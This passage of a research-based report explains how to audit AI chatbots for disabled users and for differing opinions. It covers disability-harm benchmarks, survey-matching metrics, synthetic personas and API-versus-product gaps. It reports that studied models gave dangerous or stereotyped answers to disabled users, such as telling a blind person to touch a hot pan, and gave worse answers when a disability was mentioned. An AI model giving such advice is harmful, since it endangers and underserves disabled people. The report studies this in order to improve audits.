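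The system may talk or scroll too quickly, or give the customer too little time. A deaf participant in the foundation's survey would have accepted slower captions if they were better. The auditor can vary how long a voice assistant waits after the customer stops speaking before it replies, and count how often it cuts people off. A longer wait helps someone who stutters or needs time to find a word, but it delays every reply, so customers should be able to set it themselves. Testers should also leave a task halfway and return ten minutes later, to see whether the system has kept their place or logged them out.

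### Three benchmarks for chatbots

Researchers have also built standard sets of questions about disability, which cost far less than sessions with testers. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), three researchers at Microsoft, built *DisaBench*, the most careful of the three sets here. They held five workshops with over 100 disabled people to work out what kinds of harm to look for. Their list of 12 includes dangerous advice, stereotypes, pity, and answers that are too long or inconsistently formatted for some readers. Disabled contributors could in effect veto a category they didn't recognise as a real harm.

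The researchers sent 175 prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4: 81 ordinary questions and 94 attempts to provoke a harmful answer. Four annotators with lived experience of disability judged the 525 answers, two per answer, without knowing which model had written each one. After a fifth person settled the disagreements, 32.0% of Llama's answers, 22.9% of Grok's and 16.0% of Phi's counted as harmful. Ordinary questions drew harmful answers 13.9% of the time. For example, one model told a blind person to touch a hot pan to find out whether an egg was done. Two automatic filters for toxic language caught 1% and 2% of the harmful answers, because hardly any contained abuse.

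Prompts about vision led to harmful answers 37.3% of the time, compared with 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning. The prompts differed between categories, so these rates aren't a clean comparison between groups. Each category has only 10 to 32 prompts, all in English, and nobody on the team was Deaf. Microsoft also makes Phi-4, the model with the lowest harm rate, but the annotators couldn't see the models' names, which reduces the risk of bias in its favor.

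*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) paired 234 neutral questions with versions that mention each of nine types of disability, and sent them to 21 models. For example, "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" became the same question from a person with a speech impairment. Another language model scored the answers for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. For GPT-4o, 49% of the answers to the disability versions scored at least 5% lower than the answer to the neutral version. The lowest share was 23%, for Phi-3.5-mini.

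These percentages count the answers that got worse without subtracting those that got better, so random variation alone would produce a number well above zero. But the average score also fell for every model, so chance can't explain everything. The lower scores could reflect harder questions instead of prejudice, because advising a deaf employee on tools for remote meetings takes more specialised knowledge than advising employees in general. Still, some of the answers were plainly bad. One recommended captions for blind people, and another recommended a screen reader, which reads text aloud, for deaf students.

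The researchers also measured tone with a program that looks up positive and negative words. Its scores fell most often for hearing impairments, in 67% of pairs. Such a program may give an answer a lower score just because it contains a phrase like "hearing loss", so the lower scores are weak evidence of a negative attitude.

*Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces can become more accessible, and counted how many of the same nine groups each answer covered. The average ranged from 44% of the groups for a small Qwen model to 64% for GPT-4.1. Detailed advice was rare. Even GPT-4.1 gave detailed advice about vision in only 34% of its answers, and no model gave detailed advice about genetic and developmental conditions.

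GPT-4.1 also drafted the questions and judged the answers, so its first place means little. A second judge from another company mostly agreed about which groups an answer covered (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), which makes the differences between groups more believable. The researchers cut answers off at 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words, which leaves about 40 words per group. They also rewarded models for covering more groups, but a chatbot that did this in every answer would be harder to use for people who struggle with long texts.

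People with speech impairments came last in both *AccessEval* and the audit of advice.

| Type of disability | *AccessEval*: answers that got worse | Advice audit: GPT-4.1's answers that cover the group |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 37% | 91% |
| Mental health and behaviour | 37% | 51% |
| Genetic and developmental | 41% | 40% |
| Mobility | 42% | 89% |
| Hearing | 42% | 80% |
| Speech | 48% | 26% |

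All the models in these three benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for current models. The list of harms in *DisaBench* and the neglect of speech are still useful guides to what to test.

### Why a prompt can't replace a tester

Adding "I am blind" to a prompt tests how a chatbot responds when someone discloses a disability. This is useful to know, but most disabled customers checking a balance have no reason to mention their disability. The auditor who typed the prompt can also see the screen, use a mouse and skim the answer. Such a test cannot reproduce any of the difficulties in the earlier tests, such as being cut off during a pause or missing an error in a photo.

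The prompts are also often about disabled people instead of from them. A language model wrote the questions in *AccessEval*, many of them in the voice of a parent, teacher or employer. And a test that inserts "vision impairment" into a sentence doesn't distinguish between people who share that label but have different needs. For example, one person with low vision may use an app with enlarged text, and another may use the same app with speech.

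### Recruiting and paying testers

*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech. Fewer than 20% reported working with people who stutter or with speech therapists. Most of those involved them in collecting or labelling data, and only seven involved them in evaluation. By the evaluation stage, researchers have usually decided what counts as a correct transcript, though people who stutter could have helped them decide.

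Testers should therefore join before the auditor decides on the tasks and what counts as success. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026), the main report on the survey described above, credits 19 disability organisations with helping to shape its questions. Such organisations are also a good way to find testers, but the choice of organisation affects who takes part. The Speech Accessibility Project at first recruited only people with Parkinson's disease, so they provided 73% of the training speech in its first competition. The *DisaBench* workshops drew on a network of disabled employees, which would miss disabled people without a job. The bank should also look for people who gave up on its assistant, since a survey of current users would miss them.

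Evaluators should choose disabled participants by the tasks they find difficult and the equipment they use, as well as by diagnosis. More recordings from the same few people don't make up for a shortage of participants. Nguyen and colleagues had 508 recordings of people who had had a stroke, but these came from only four speakers, and the plausible range for that group's error rate was 3% to 17%.

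The bank should pay testers what it pays other specialists, and by the hour, because paying per completed task would give the least money to the people the system serves worst. The paid hours should include breaks and time spent setting up equipment, and the bank should cover interpreters, assistants and travel separately. Some testers receive benefits that depend on their income, so the bank should agree with them in advance on the amount and timing of payments. Anyone who stops early should still get the full fee.

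Sessions should also have limits. Kim and colleagues capped theirs at 60 to 90 minutes and let annotators skip material they found distressing. In the foundation's survey, only 17% of disabled users would choose a tool over a human to read sensitive information if the tool shared images with a technology company. To protect their privacy, testers should therefore get invented bank letters instead of photographing their own.

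### When testers disagree about harm

Even people with direct experience of disability often disagree. The two *DisaBench* annotators gave different verdicts on 143 of the 525 answers. They agreed most about physical danger and stereotypes, but agreed about pity barely more often than by chance, because a remark that seems kind to one person can seem condescending to another.

How the auditor settles disputed answers can change the result more than the choice of model does. Both annotators called 67 of the 525 answers harmful, so the harm rate is 13% if none of the disputed answers counts and 40% (210/525) if all of them do. The published figure of 23.6% depends on one person, who had experience attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses but no experience of living with a disability. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience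 matched the category.

An auditor should publish the full range of testers' judgments and record which testers objected and why. One credible objection that an answer is physically dangerous should be enough to send it to an expert, such as a pharmacist for a medicine label. A majority vote would be a poor safeguard, because the only blind tester in a group may be the only one who knows the advice is dangerous.

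Testers may disagree about wording. Some people prefer "disabled person" and others "person with a disability", and the French equivalent of "handicapped" is an official term, although the English word is offensive. The chatbot can use any term the customer uses for themselves. If testers still disagree about tone, the auditor should report a difference in preferences rather than force a single verdict of harmful or safe.

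### Testing the whole combination

Many disabled people use a chatbot through other technology, such as a screen reader, a switch that replaces the keyboard, or a device that speaks what they type. The chatbot and the other technology may each work alone but fail together. One participant in the foundation's survey found that AI captions were terrible at transcribing the voices of some communication devices. A bank's voice assistant might have the same problem, and testing it with recordings of human speech wouldn't reveal it.

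For a screen reader, the test should start at the login page and end with a completed task, on the tester's own equipment and with their usual settings. Testers should try to:

- find the message box and send a request using only the keyboard
- notice that a reply has arrived, and hear it once, from beginning to end
- interrupt a long reply and go back to one sentence in it
- find a number in a table and know which row and column it belongs to
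- correct a mistake before the bank acts on it

Chatbots usually display a reply a few words at a time. A screen reader may announce every fragment, start over with each new one, or stay silent. Formatting that helps sighted readers can also make a reply harder to listen to, for instance when the screen reader speaks the name of every emoji.

To find the cause of a failure, the auditor can save the chatbot's reply and give it to some testers in the chat window and to others as a plain document, with all of them using the same screen reader. If 18 of 20 people find the fee in the document but only 9 of 20 find it in the chat window, the wording is mostly fine and the bank should repair the window. If only 9 of 20 find it in each, the reply itself is probably the problem.

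The bank can't test every screen reader with every browser and phone, so it should begin with the combinations its customers use most, then add some older ones, because not everyone can afford to upgrade. It should repeat a short version of the test whenever the model or the chat window changes. Updates to browsers and screen readers can also break a working combination, so customers need a way to report problems that doesn't depend on the chatbot.

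## Measuring whether answers fit different people's preferences

Questions of preference, such as whether a city should close more streets to cars, have no correct answer to grade against. To judge how well a chatbot handles one, an auditor has to decide what the chatbot should do when people disagree, and whose disagreement matters.

### Three aims for one question

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three aims:

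- Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
- Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a perspective that someone specifies.
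- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the people in a chosen population give it.

Wu and Bodhwani apply all three to car-free streets. In their invented example, 50% of people want the city to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep car access as it is.

| Aim | A good result | Where it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One reply explains all three positions | Advice |
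| Steerable | Told to put people with limited mobility first, the chatbot reasons consistently from that priority | Customised assistants |
| Distributional | Over 100 runs, the chatbot picks the three positions about 50, 30 and 20 times | Trying out a survey before paying for it |

A chatbot can't meet all these aims with the same reply. If it matches the 50/30/20 split, each person gets one opinion picked by chance, which is a poor way to advise anyone. Always explaining all three positions wouldn't reproduce the split. For a bank's assistant, the distributional aim seems to suit few customers, if any. The Overton aim suits a customer who asks whether to pay off a mortgage early or invest the money, while one who avoids interest for religious reasons needs a steerable assistant.

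Presenting every position can give a fringe view as much space as a popular one, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest also stating how much support each has. Steering a chatbot toward particular perspectives requires someone to decide which ones it may adopt. If the aim is to match a population, it isn't obvious which one to choose for a chatbot with users all over the world.

### Whose preferences are the reference

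Wu and Bodhwani therefore combine each aim with a reference population, which can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. They found 29 works that specified both an aim and a reference clearly enough to classify. Some works appear more than once in the table.

| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
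| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The two zeros in the first row mark the most important gaps in the research. Researchers have asked whether chatbots cover the views of a population as a whole, but not whether they cover the views found within a specific group, such as older people or Nigerians.

To compare a model's answers with a population's, an auditor can use the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

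P(y) is the share of people who choose answer y, and Q(y) is the share of the model's answers that are y. The distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for Q to match P. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the model never gives an answer that any person chooses.

In the earlier example, where the model swapped two equal-sized groups, the distance is 0 overall but 0.6 for each group.

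| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A model can also omit an answer entirely and still have a small distance. Suppose a subgroup splits 70/20/10 over three answers. A model that splits 70/30/0 has a distance of only 0.1, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A model that splits 60/30/10 has the same distance and gives all three answers. The auditor should therefore report any answers the model never gives, along with the distance.

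### Comparing models with opinion surveys

Researchers usually take the human answers for this comparison from opinion surveys. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave each answer letter and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

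They didn't use total variation distance, because it ignores the order of the answers. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" both have a distance of 1, though the first is much closer. Santurkar and colleagues instead counted how many steps along the scale the model's answers would have to move:

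fit = 1 − average steps / (number of options − 1)

The first model gets 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and the second gets 0.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models that are now of historical interest. Those trained on human ratings had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One of them, text-davinci-003, had a fit of 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people, while an older model with only pretraining had fits of 0.80 and 0.81. None of the nine fitted the views of people over 65, widowed people or Mormons well.

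Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did the same across countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The Anthropic model they tested answered most like people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. When asked questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model still didn't answer most like the people who speak those languages.

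In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested ten more recent models using the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They avoided the World Values Survey partly because models have probably seen its questions and results in training. They asked each model every question 20 times, in English, and took its most common answer. The table shows four of the models.

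| Model | Average agreement with respondents | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.75 | 21% |
| Mistral Large | 0.71 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.61 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.58 | 5% |

Agreement with the models was higher among richer and better-educated people and in the more western countries. A person's country predicted agreement about as well as 15 other traits combined, including age, income and religion, and country and those traits together predicted it much better than either did alone. An auditor who reported results only by country, as most earlier studies did, would therefore miss much of the variation between people.

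The agreement scores are harder to interpret. Wightman and colleagues compare one answer per model with each person's answer, dividing the distance between them by the number of options, so even two people at opposite ends of a five-point scale would get an agreement score of 0.2. On any question, the median answer gets the highest possible average score. Claude may therefore lead only because its answers are closer to the median, and a model could top this table without representing the range of opinion at all. The scores also leave out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions, where the differences between groups may be largest.

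Surveys were designed for people, and Durmus and colleagues warn that it isn't clear what they measure when a model answers them. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) defends using standardised surveys on practical grounds, since no other source yet both asks the same questions across many countries and records who each respondent is.

### Testing whether a model can follow a perspective

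For steerable pluralism, a changed answer isn't enough. The auditor has to check that it moved towards the people concerned. Wu and Bodhwani suggest calculating

improvement = distance before steering − distance after steering

with both distances measured from the group's real answers. The test should include questions on which the group agrees with everyone else, where steering should change very little.

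Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt brought a model's answers closer to that country's on average, but moved them further away on at least one question. About 31% of Russians told Pew that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how someone from Russia would respond, so it went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. It chose "morally acceptable" 0.5% of the time, compared with 42% of Russians. An auditor who looked only at the average would have concluded that naming the country worked.

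Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of describing an American group to a model, including telling it to pretend to be a member. This usually made the model's answers fit the group's views a little better, but the groups that were poorly served by default remained so.

Language and nationality are easy to confuse in these tests. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) helps separate them by using English questions for Britain, Kenya and the United States, and Arabic ones for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. If the model's answers differ between Kenya and Britain, the language can't be the reason.

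For many perspectives, there is no survey to compare the AI system's answers with, so the auditor should ask people who hold the perspective to judge the answers. For example, if a customer asks for financial advice that avoids interest, people who follow that rule should judge whether the advice follows it.

### Asking people to rate the answers

Someone may disagree with a chatbot's reply and still find it useful, so an opinion survey can't show whether people like what a chatbot writes. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 models in late 2023. Each person was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each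 reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can compare groups or follow one individual.

Before the conversations, participants also rated how important various qualities were. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a chatbot should reflect their values, with ratings that averaged 54 and spread widely on both sides, so a chatbot that mirrored every user's opinions would annoy some of them. The ratings were also only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for preferring a reply, so an auditor should watch people choose as well as ask them what they want.

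The sample covers many countries, but at least 300 people came from the United Kingdom and at least 300 from the United States. That leaves at most 900 from everywhere else, too few to describe most countries. All the participants spoke English and did paid tasks online. The models had to answer in 50 words or fewer, which is hardly enough to explain three positions on an issue. People can also rate only the replies they see, a limit that Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with a later dataset, Community Alignment.

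### Counting the viewpoints an answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built the first large test of the Overton aim. (Poole-Dayan also led the experiment with user biographies.) They took 45 questions about values and everyday life from PRISM, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age, and added 15 political ones. A sample of 1,208 people, chosen to resemble the US population, then did three things for each question they received:

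1. They wrote a short answer of their own.
2. They rated how well each of eight models' replies represented their perspective, from 1 to 5.
3. They voted on whether they agreed with other participants' answers.

An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group represents a viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the people in that group rate the reply at least 4 on average. The model's score is the share of viewpoints its reply covers, averaged over all questions.

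Scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V3. Only Gemma's differed reliably from the average, so the order of the other models means little. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. On gun control, seven models covered none of the six viewpoints, and the eighth, OpenAI's o4-mini, covered two, held by 66% of the participants.

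The share of viewpoints a model covers can differ greatly from the share of people who hold them. On whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, but only 7% of participants held those four. DeepSeek V3 covered six, held by 90%. When each viewpoint is weighted by the number of people who hold it, the models' ranking depends on the topic. o4-mini scored highest on the political questions (0.54) and lowest on the others (0.47), while DeepSeek V3 scored 0.27 on the political questions and had the highest score on the others (0.62), so a bank could not use either ranking to choose a model for financial advice.

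The main weakness is how few people are behind each viewpoint. The 28,992 ratings work out at three questions per participant and about 60 participants per question. On defunding the police, the algorithm found 17 viewpoints, or three to four people each on average. Some of these viewpoints may be individuals with unusual votes, but each counts as much in the unweighted score as a viewpoint shared by half the sample. In support of the groupings, people approved of 85% of the answers written by others with the same viewpoint and 49% of those written by everyone else, though some difference was bound to appear because the algorithm used those same votes to form the groups.

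The score also has no penalty for including views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani recommend two measures:

coverage = human views in the reply / all human views

validity = human views in the reply / all views in the reply

If people hold four views and a chatbot lists ten, including all four, its coverage is 100% but its validity is 40%.

Repeating such a study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would rate each reply. Its ranking of the eight models correlated closely with the human ranking (0.88), but it identified only one of the top two and overrated Claude. On the political questions it gave Grok 4 a score of 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19. Google makes both the grader and the lowest-scoring model, so bias towards Google's own models is not an obvious worry.

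Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, took their viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit discussions instead. They broke the comments into single claims, grouped similar ones and checked how many groups a model's reply covered. Coverage fell when users revealed their beliefs first. This is a serious problem for advice, because people who ask about a contested subject often mention their own view. A test with neutral questions, such as Poole-Dayan and colleagues', may therefore overstate how many views real users see.

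A reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to Reddit. The reviewers also wanted evidence that higher scores match what people perceive as pluralism. Poole-Dayan and colleagues get this directly by asking people.

### Whether the format decides the answer

Most of the survey comparisons use multiple-choice questions, but few people talk to a chatbot that way. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that people agree or disagree with. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick an option. Models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced to choose, and their answers changed again when they could write freely. Answers also varied with the method of forcing and the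 wording of the statement.

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA measure a model's opinions by the probabilities it gives to the answer options. But according to research cited in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the option a model gives the highest probability often isn't the one it chooses in writing. Models also react to changes in wording that don't affect people. When researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options, the models' answers moved towards an even split. A model that answered at random would look most like whichever group was most evenly divided, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that it shared that group's opinions.

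Defenders of fixed answer choices have two replies. Santurkar and colleagues found that their main results held when they changed the prompts and the order of the options. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that models lean in the same political direction on many questionnaires, and argues that a fixed format makes large comparisons practical. Both replies are reasonable for averages, since an average over 1,498 questions can be stable even when many individual answers aren't. But agreement between questionnaires doesn't show what a model will write when someone asks for advice. The 2025 paper accepts this limit and applies its results only to structured tests.

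The test's format can even determine which aim a model appears to meet. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett re-examined the finding that models give less varied answers after training on human preferences. They found that the trained models mostly left out unhelpful material and wrote longer replies, each combining what a model without that training would have spread over several. Such a model would do badly on a test that counts how often it picks each option, and better on a test of how many views a reply covers. The scores of 0.35 to 0.43 suggest that those longer replies still leave out a lot.

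For a bank, the safest approach is to collect questions in customers' own words, write several versions of each, and let the model answer freely. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* describes a method for comparing the spread of free answers from models and from people without a preset list of opinions.

### Synthetic personas in place of people

A cheaper method is to survey a model instead of people, telling it to answer as, for example, a 70-year-old widow from Ohio. With enough such personas, a company can run a survey in an afternoon.

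The simulated people tend to be too alike. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which they varied less than real people on 154 of 164 measures. In that study, the correlation between a simulated person's answers and the real person's was at most about 0.2. The paper also cites a study in which 68% to 83% of effects absent among real people appeared as significant in synthetic data.

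*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) seems at first to contradict this. It concludes that models exaggerate the differences between groups instead of flattening them. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%.

These numbers don't settle the matter, because the share that a trait explains depends on two things:

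share explained = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

If the variation between political groups is 1 and the variation within them is 9, politics explains 10% of the total variation. If a model gets every group's average exactly right but makes the members of each group nearly identical, the variation within groups might fall to 0.5. Politics would then explain 1/1.5, or 67%, even though the model hasn't exaggerated the differences between the groups. The simulation is still a stereotype, because it makes everyone in a group think nearly alike.

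An auditor should therefore check the spread within each group and the gap between groups separately. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another support a policy. A model that predicts 52% and 48% has shrunk the gap from 20 points to 4, while one that predicts 70% and 30% has doubled it. The two models' distances from the real answers are 0.08 and 0.10, so distance alone would barely distinguish the model that shrinks the gap from the one that exaggerates it. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) measures the shrinking and exaggeration of such gaps separately, and *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) compares the average for each age group as well as the difference between the groups.

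People who use synthetic respondents reply that better methods exist. The best evidence for this is probably a study, summarised in *Probable but Not Valid*, that built simulations of 1,052 Americans from interviews with them. The simulations predicted a person's survey answers almost as well as the person's own earlier answers did, and better than simulations built only from demographics. But this method requires interviewing people first, so it extends what a company knows about real people and can't replace asking them.

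Another reply is that models describe a group better than they impersonate its members, as *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes. The auditor can ask the model what share of people over 65 would choose each option, instead of asking it to be 500 different pensioners. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that combining descriptions of several groups brought small models 8% to 26% closer to human answers than an earlier method that combined several models. The improvement doesn't show that each group's description was right, since errors can cancel out, as in the example with the reversed groups.

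Training a model on survey data is more disputed. It has improved accuracy in some studies, but *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) finds that it can erase differences between cultures. A company also can't easily correct the errors afterwards, because the groups that models favour vary by model and topic, according to research cited in *Population Fidelity* (2026).

A bank could reasonably use synthetic customers to find confusing questions before a real survey, but it shouldn't use them to decide what its customers want. This is especially true for customers from small groups, because the bank has the fewest real answers from them to check the synthetic ones against.

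### How much demographics explain

If age, sex and ethnicity predicted preferences well, an auditor could learn most of what matters by comparing groups. In a pilot study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro could use different kinds of information to predict a person's rating of a reply.

| What the model knew about the person | Ratings predicted exactly | Average error, in points |
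|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation | 22% | 1.38 |
| The person's own written answer | 35% | 1.05 |
| The person's ratings of the other seven replies | 59% | 0.59 |

Ratings ran from 1 to 5, so random guessing would get 20% right. Demographics were almost useless here, but the comparison slightly favored people's other ratings. Those ratings show how generously someone rates as well as what they think, and the eight replies to a question were often similar. The test also covered only 250 ratings and measured how well Gemini used the demographic information. A statistical model fitted to real answers might use it better. Still, the result fits the survey figures, in which political views explained 10% of people's attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of their confidence in banks. It is also one reason some developers train a separate reward model on each user's ratings.

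A trait that explains little about individuals can still matter for a group. In the earlier example, 60% of customers over 65 and 40% of younger ones wanted short answers. If the two groups are the same size, age explains only 4% of the variation in what customers want. But if a bank made long answers the default, it would disappoint 60% of its older customers and 40% of its younger ones, a difference worth reporting.

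### What an auditor can claim

Each kind of result supports a narrower claim than its headline usually suggests.

| Result | What the auditor can claim | What would need more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model's survey answers are closest to those of wealthy graduates | On these questions, in this format, it chooses as they do | Its everyday advice favours them |
| The overall distance from a population is small | The model's total for each answer is about right | It is right about any subgroup |
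| Answers move towards a group's when the prompt names the group | The prompt improves the match on these questions | The answers would satisfy a particular member |
| A reply has a high Overton score | People with most of the viewpoints in the sample felt represented | The reply is accurate, or covers the views held in another country |
| People rate a reply highly | These people liked it more than the alternatives they saw | It is the best reply for them |
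| Synthetic customers prefer an answer | The preference is worth testing on people | Customers prefer it |

Wu and Bodhwani recommend that every report state the aim, the reference population, how the researchers collected the human judgments and the model's answers, and the size of each subgroup. Subgroup size is easy to leave out and can change the conclusion. If 40 of 50 respondents in a subgroup choose an option, the true share could plausibly be between about 69% and 91%, so a model that predicts 72% may be right.

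## Checking what happens in real use

A system can pass all the earlier tests and still serve some of its customers badly, because the tests differ from real use. Auditors usually send test questions to a model through its programming interface (API), the channel that other software uses. Customers use a finished product, to which the developer has added hidden instructions and often memory, web search, safety filters and a router that picks the model. Any of these can change the answer. Customers also ask messier questions than auditors do, and some give up halfway.

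### The same questions through the API and the chatbot

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer the same questions through the API and on the chatbot's website. Each question was asked five times through both, within seconds of each other. The questions came from nine benchmarks on subjects such as maths, common sense and social bias. On average, the API was 3.4 percentage points more accurate. It was also more consistent, with two runs of the same question both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the website.

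The average accuracy gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but gaps on individual benchmarks varied far more. One benchmark presents a personal dispute twice, once with the storyteller in the right and once in the wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the storyteller in both versions 28.4 points more often on the website than through the API.

API results were also a poor guide to which system was best. The API and website rankings had an average correlation of only 0.52. On the social bias questions, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). There were only 200 of these questions, so neither result is a strong reason to choose one model over the other.

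Copying a product's settings may not be enough for an auditor to imitate it through the API. Wang and colleagues added the hidden instructions that people have published for five of the systems. The API became about as inconsistent as the website, but the typical accuracy gap between the two, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness of the answers or the amount of reasoning didn't reliably help either. The researchers couldn't confirm that the website and the API ran exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from the models and not from the product around them.

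They also turned off memory and, where they could, web search. They didn't compare groups of users, so the 3.4 points aren't evidence of unequal service. A chatbot that loses 3 points for everyone leaves the gap between groups unchanged, but if it loses 1 point for fluent writers and 8 for less fluent ones, a test through the API will miss 7 points of the gap. The auditor should repeat at least part of the matched-request test in the product itself.

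Testing someone else's chatbot by asking it questions as different users is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and at that rate, asking 1,000 questions as each of two users would take 40 hours. The provider's terms may also restrict automated use. A bank testing its own assistant can ask as many questions as it likes.

### Logs, donations and the provider's own analysis

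Even a test run on the finished product uses the auditor's questions. The auditor needs real conversations to learn what customers ask and what they do after a poor answer.

Public collections of chatbot conversations are the easiest to get. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message. The answers came from WildChat, whose users agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations collected, and ShareChat, a set of conversations that people had shared publicly. Of the replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. An auditor could compare this rate between groups, but a low rate may only mean that users didn't notice the mistakes, as can happen with blind users of picture-description tools. Biswas and Lin kept only English conversations, and people probably choose unusual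 conversations to share.

People who donate their conversations can also fill in a survey about themselves, which lets the auditor compare groups without guessing who belongs to them. But donors choose what to share, and they may leave out the conversations that went worst or embarrassed them most.

The provider has the most complete record of conversations and can analyse it without having people read identifiable messages. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which pupils used Google's chatbot in maths lessons. Software removed personal details from 7,421 conversations, and another Gemini model then classified 76.4% of the chatbot's messages as asking a question to guide the pupils and only 2.1% as giving them the solution. But pupils shared tablets, so the researchers couldn't link conversations to individual test scores and don't know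 whether weaker pupils got worse help.

To compare how well its AI system serves different groups, a bank could ask customers to volunteer a group label, such as their first language, and attach it to the conversation before software removes the names. The software would count completed tasks, refusals and corrections for each group, and the bank's staff would see only the totals. To protect privacy, the bank would have to withhold the totals for very small groups, which may get the worst service, so it would still need paid testers to check those groups.

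### An audit of AI companions

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, combined donated conversations with surveys to study how chatbots respond to people who describe distress, ask for help with personal struggles or express strong beliefs. They used 145 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, two companion chatbot services, and 386 from a four-week study in which 110 people talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot every week. The surveys covered depression, anxiety, loneliness and how attached people felt to the chatbot.

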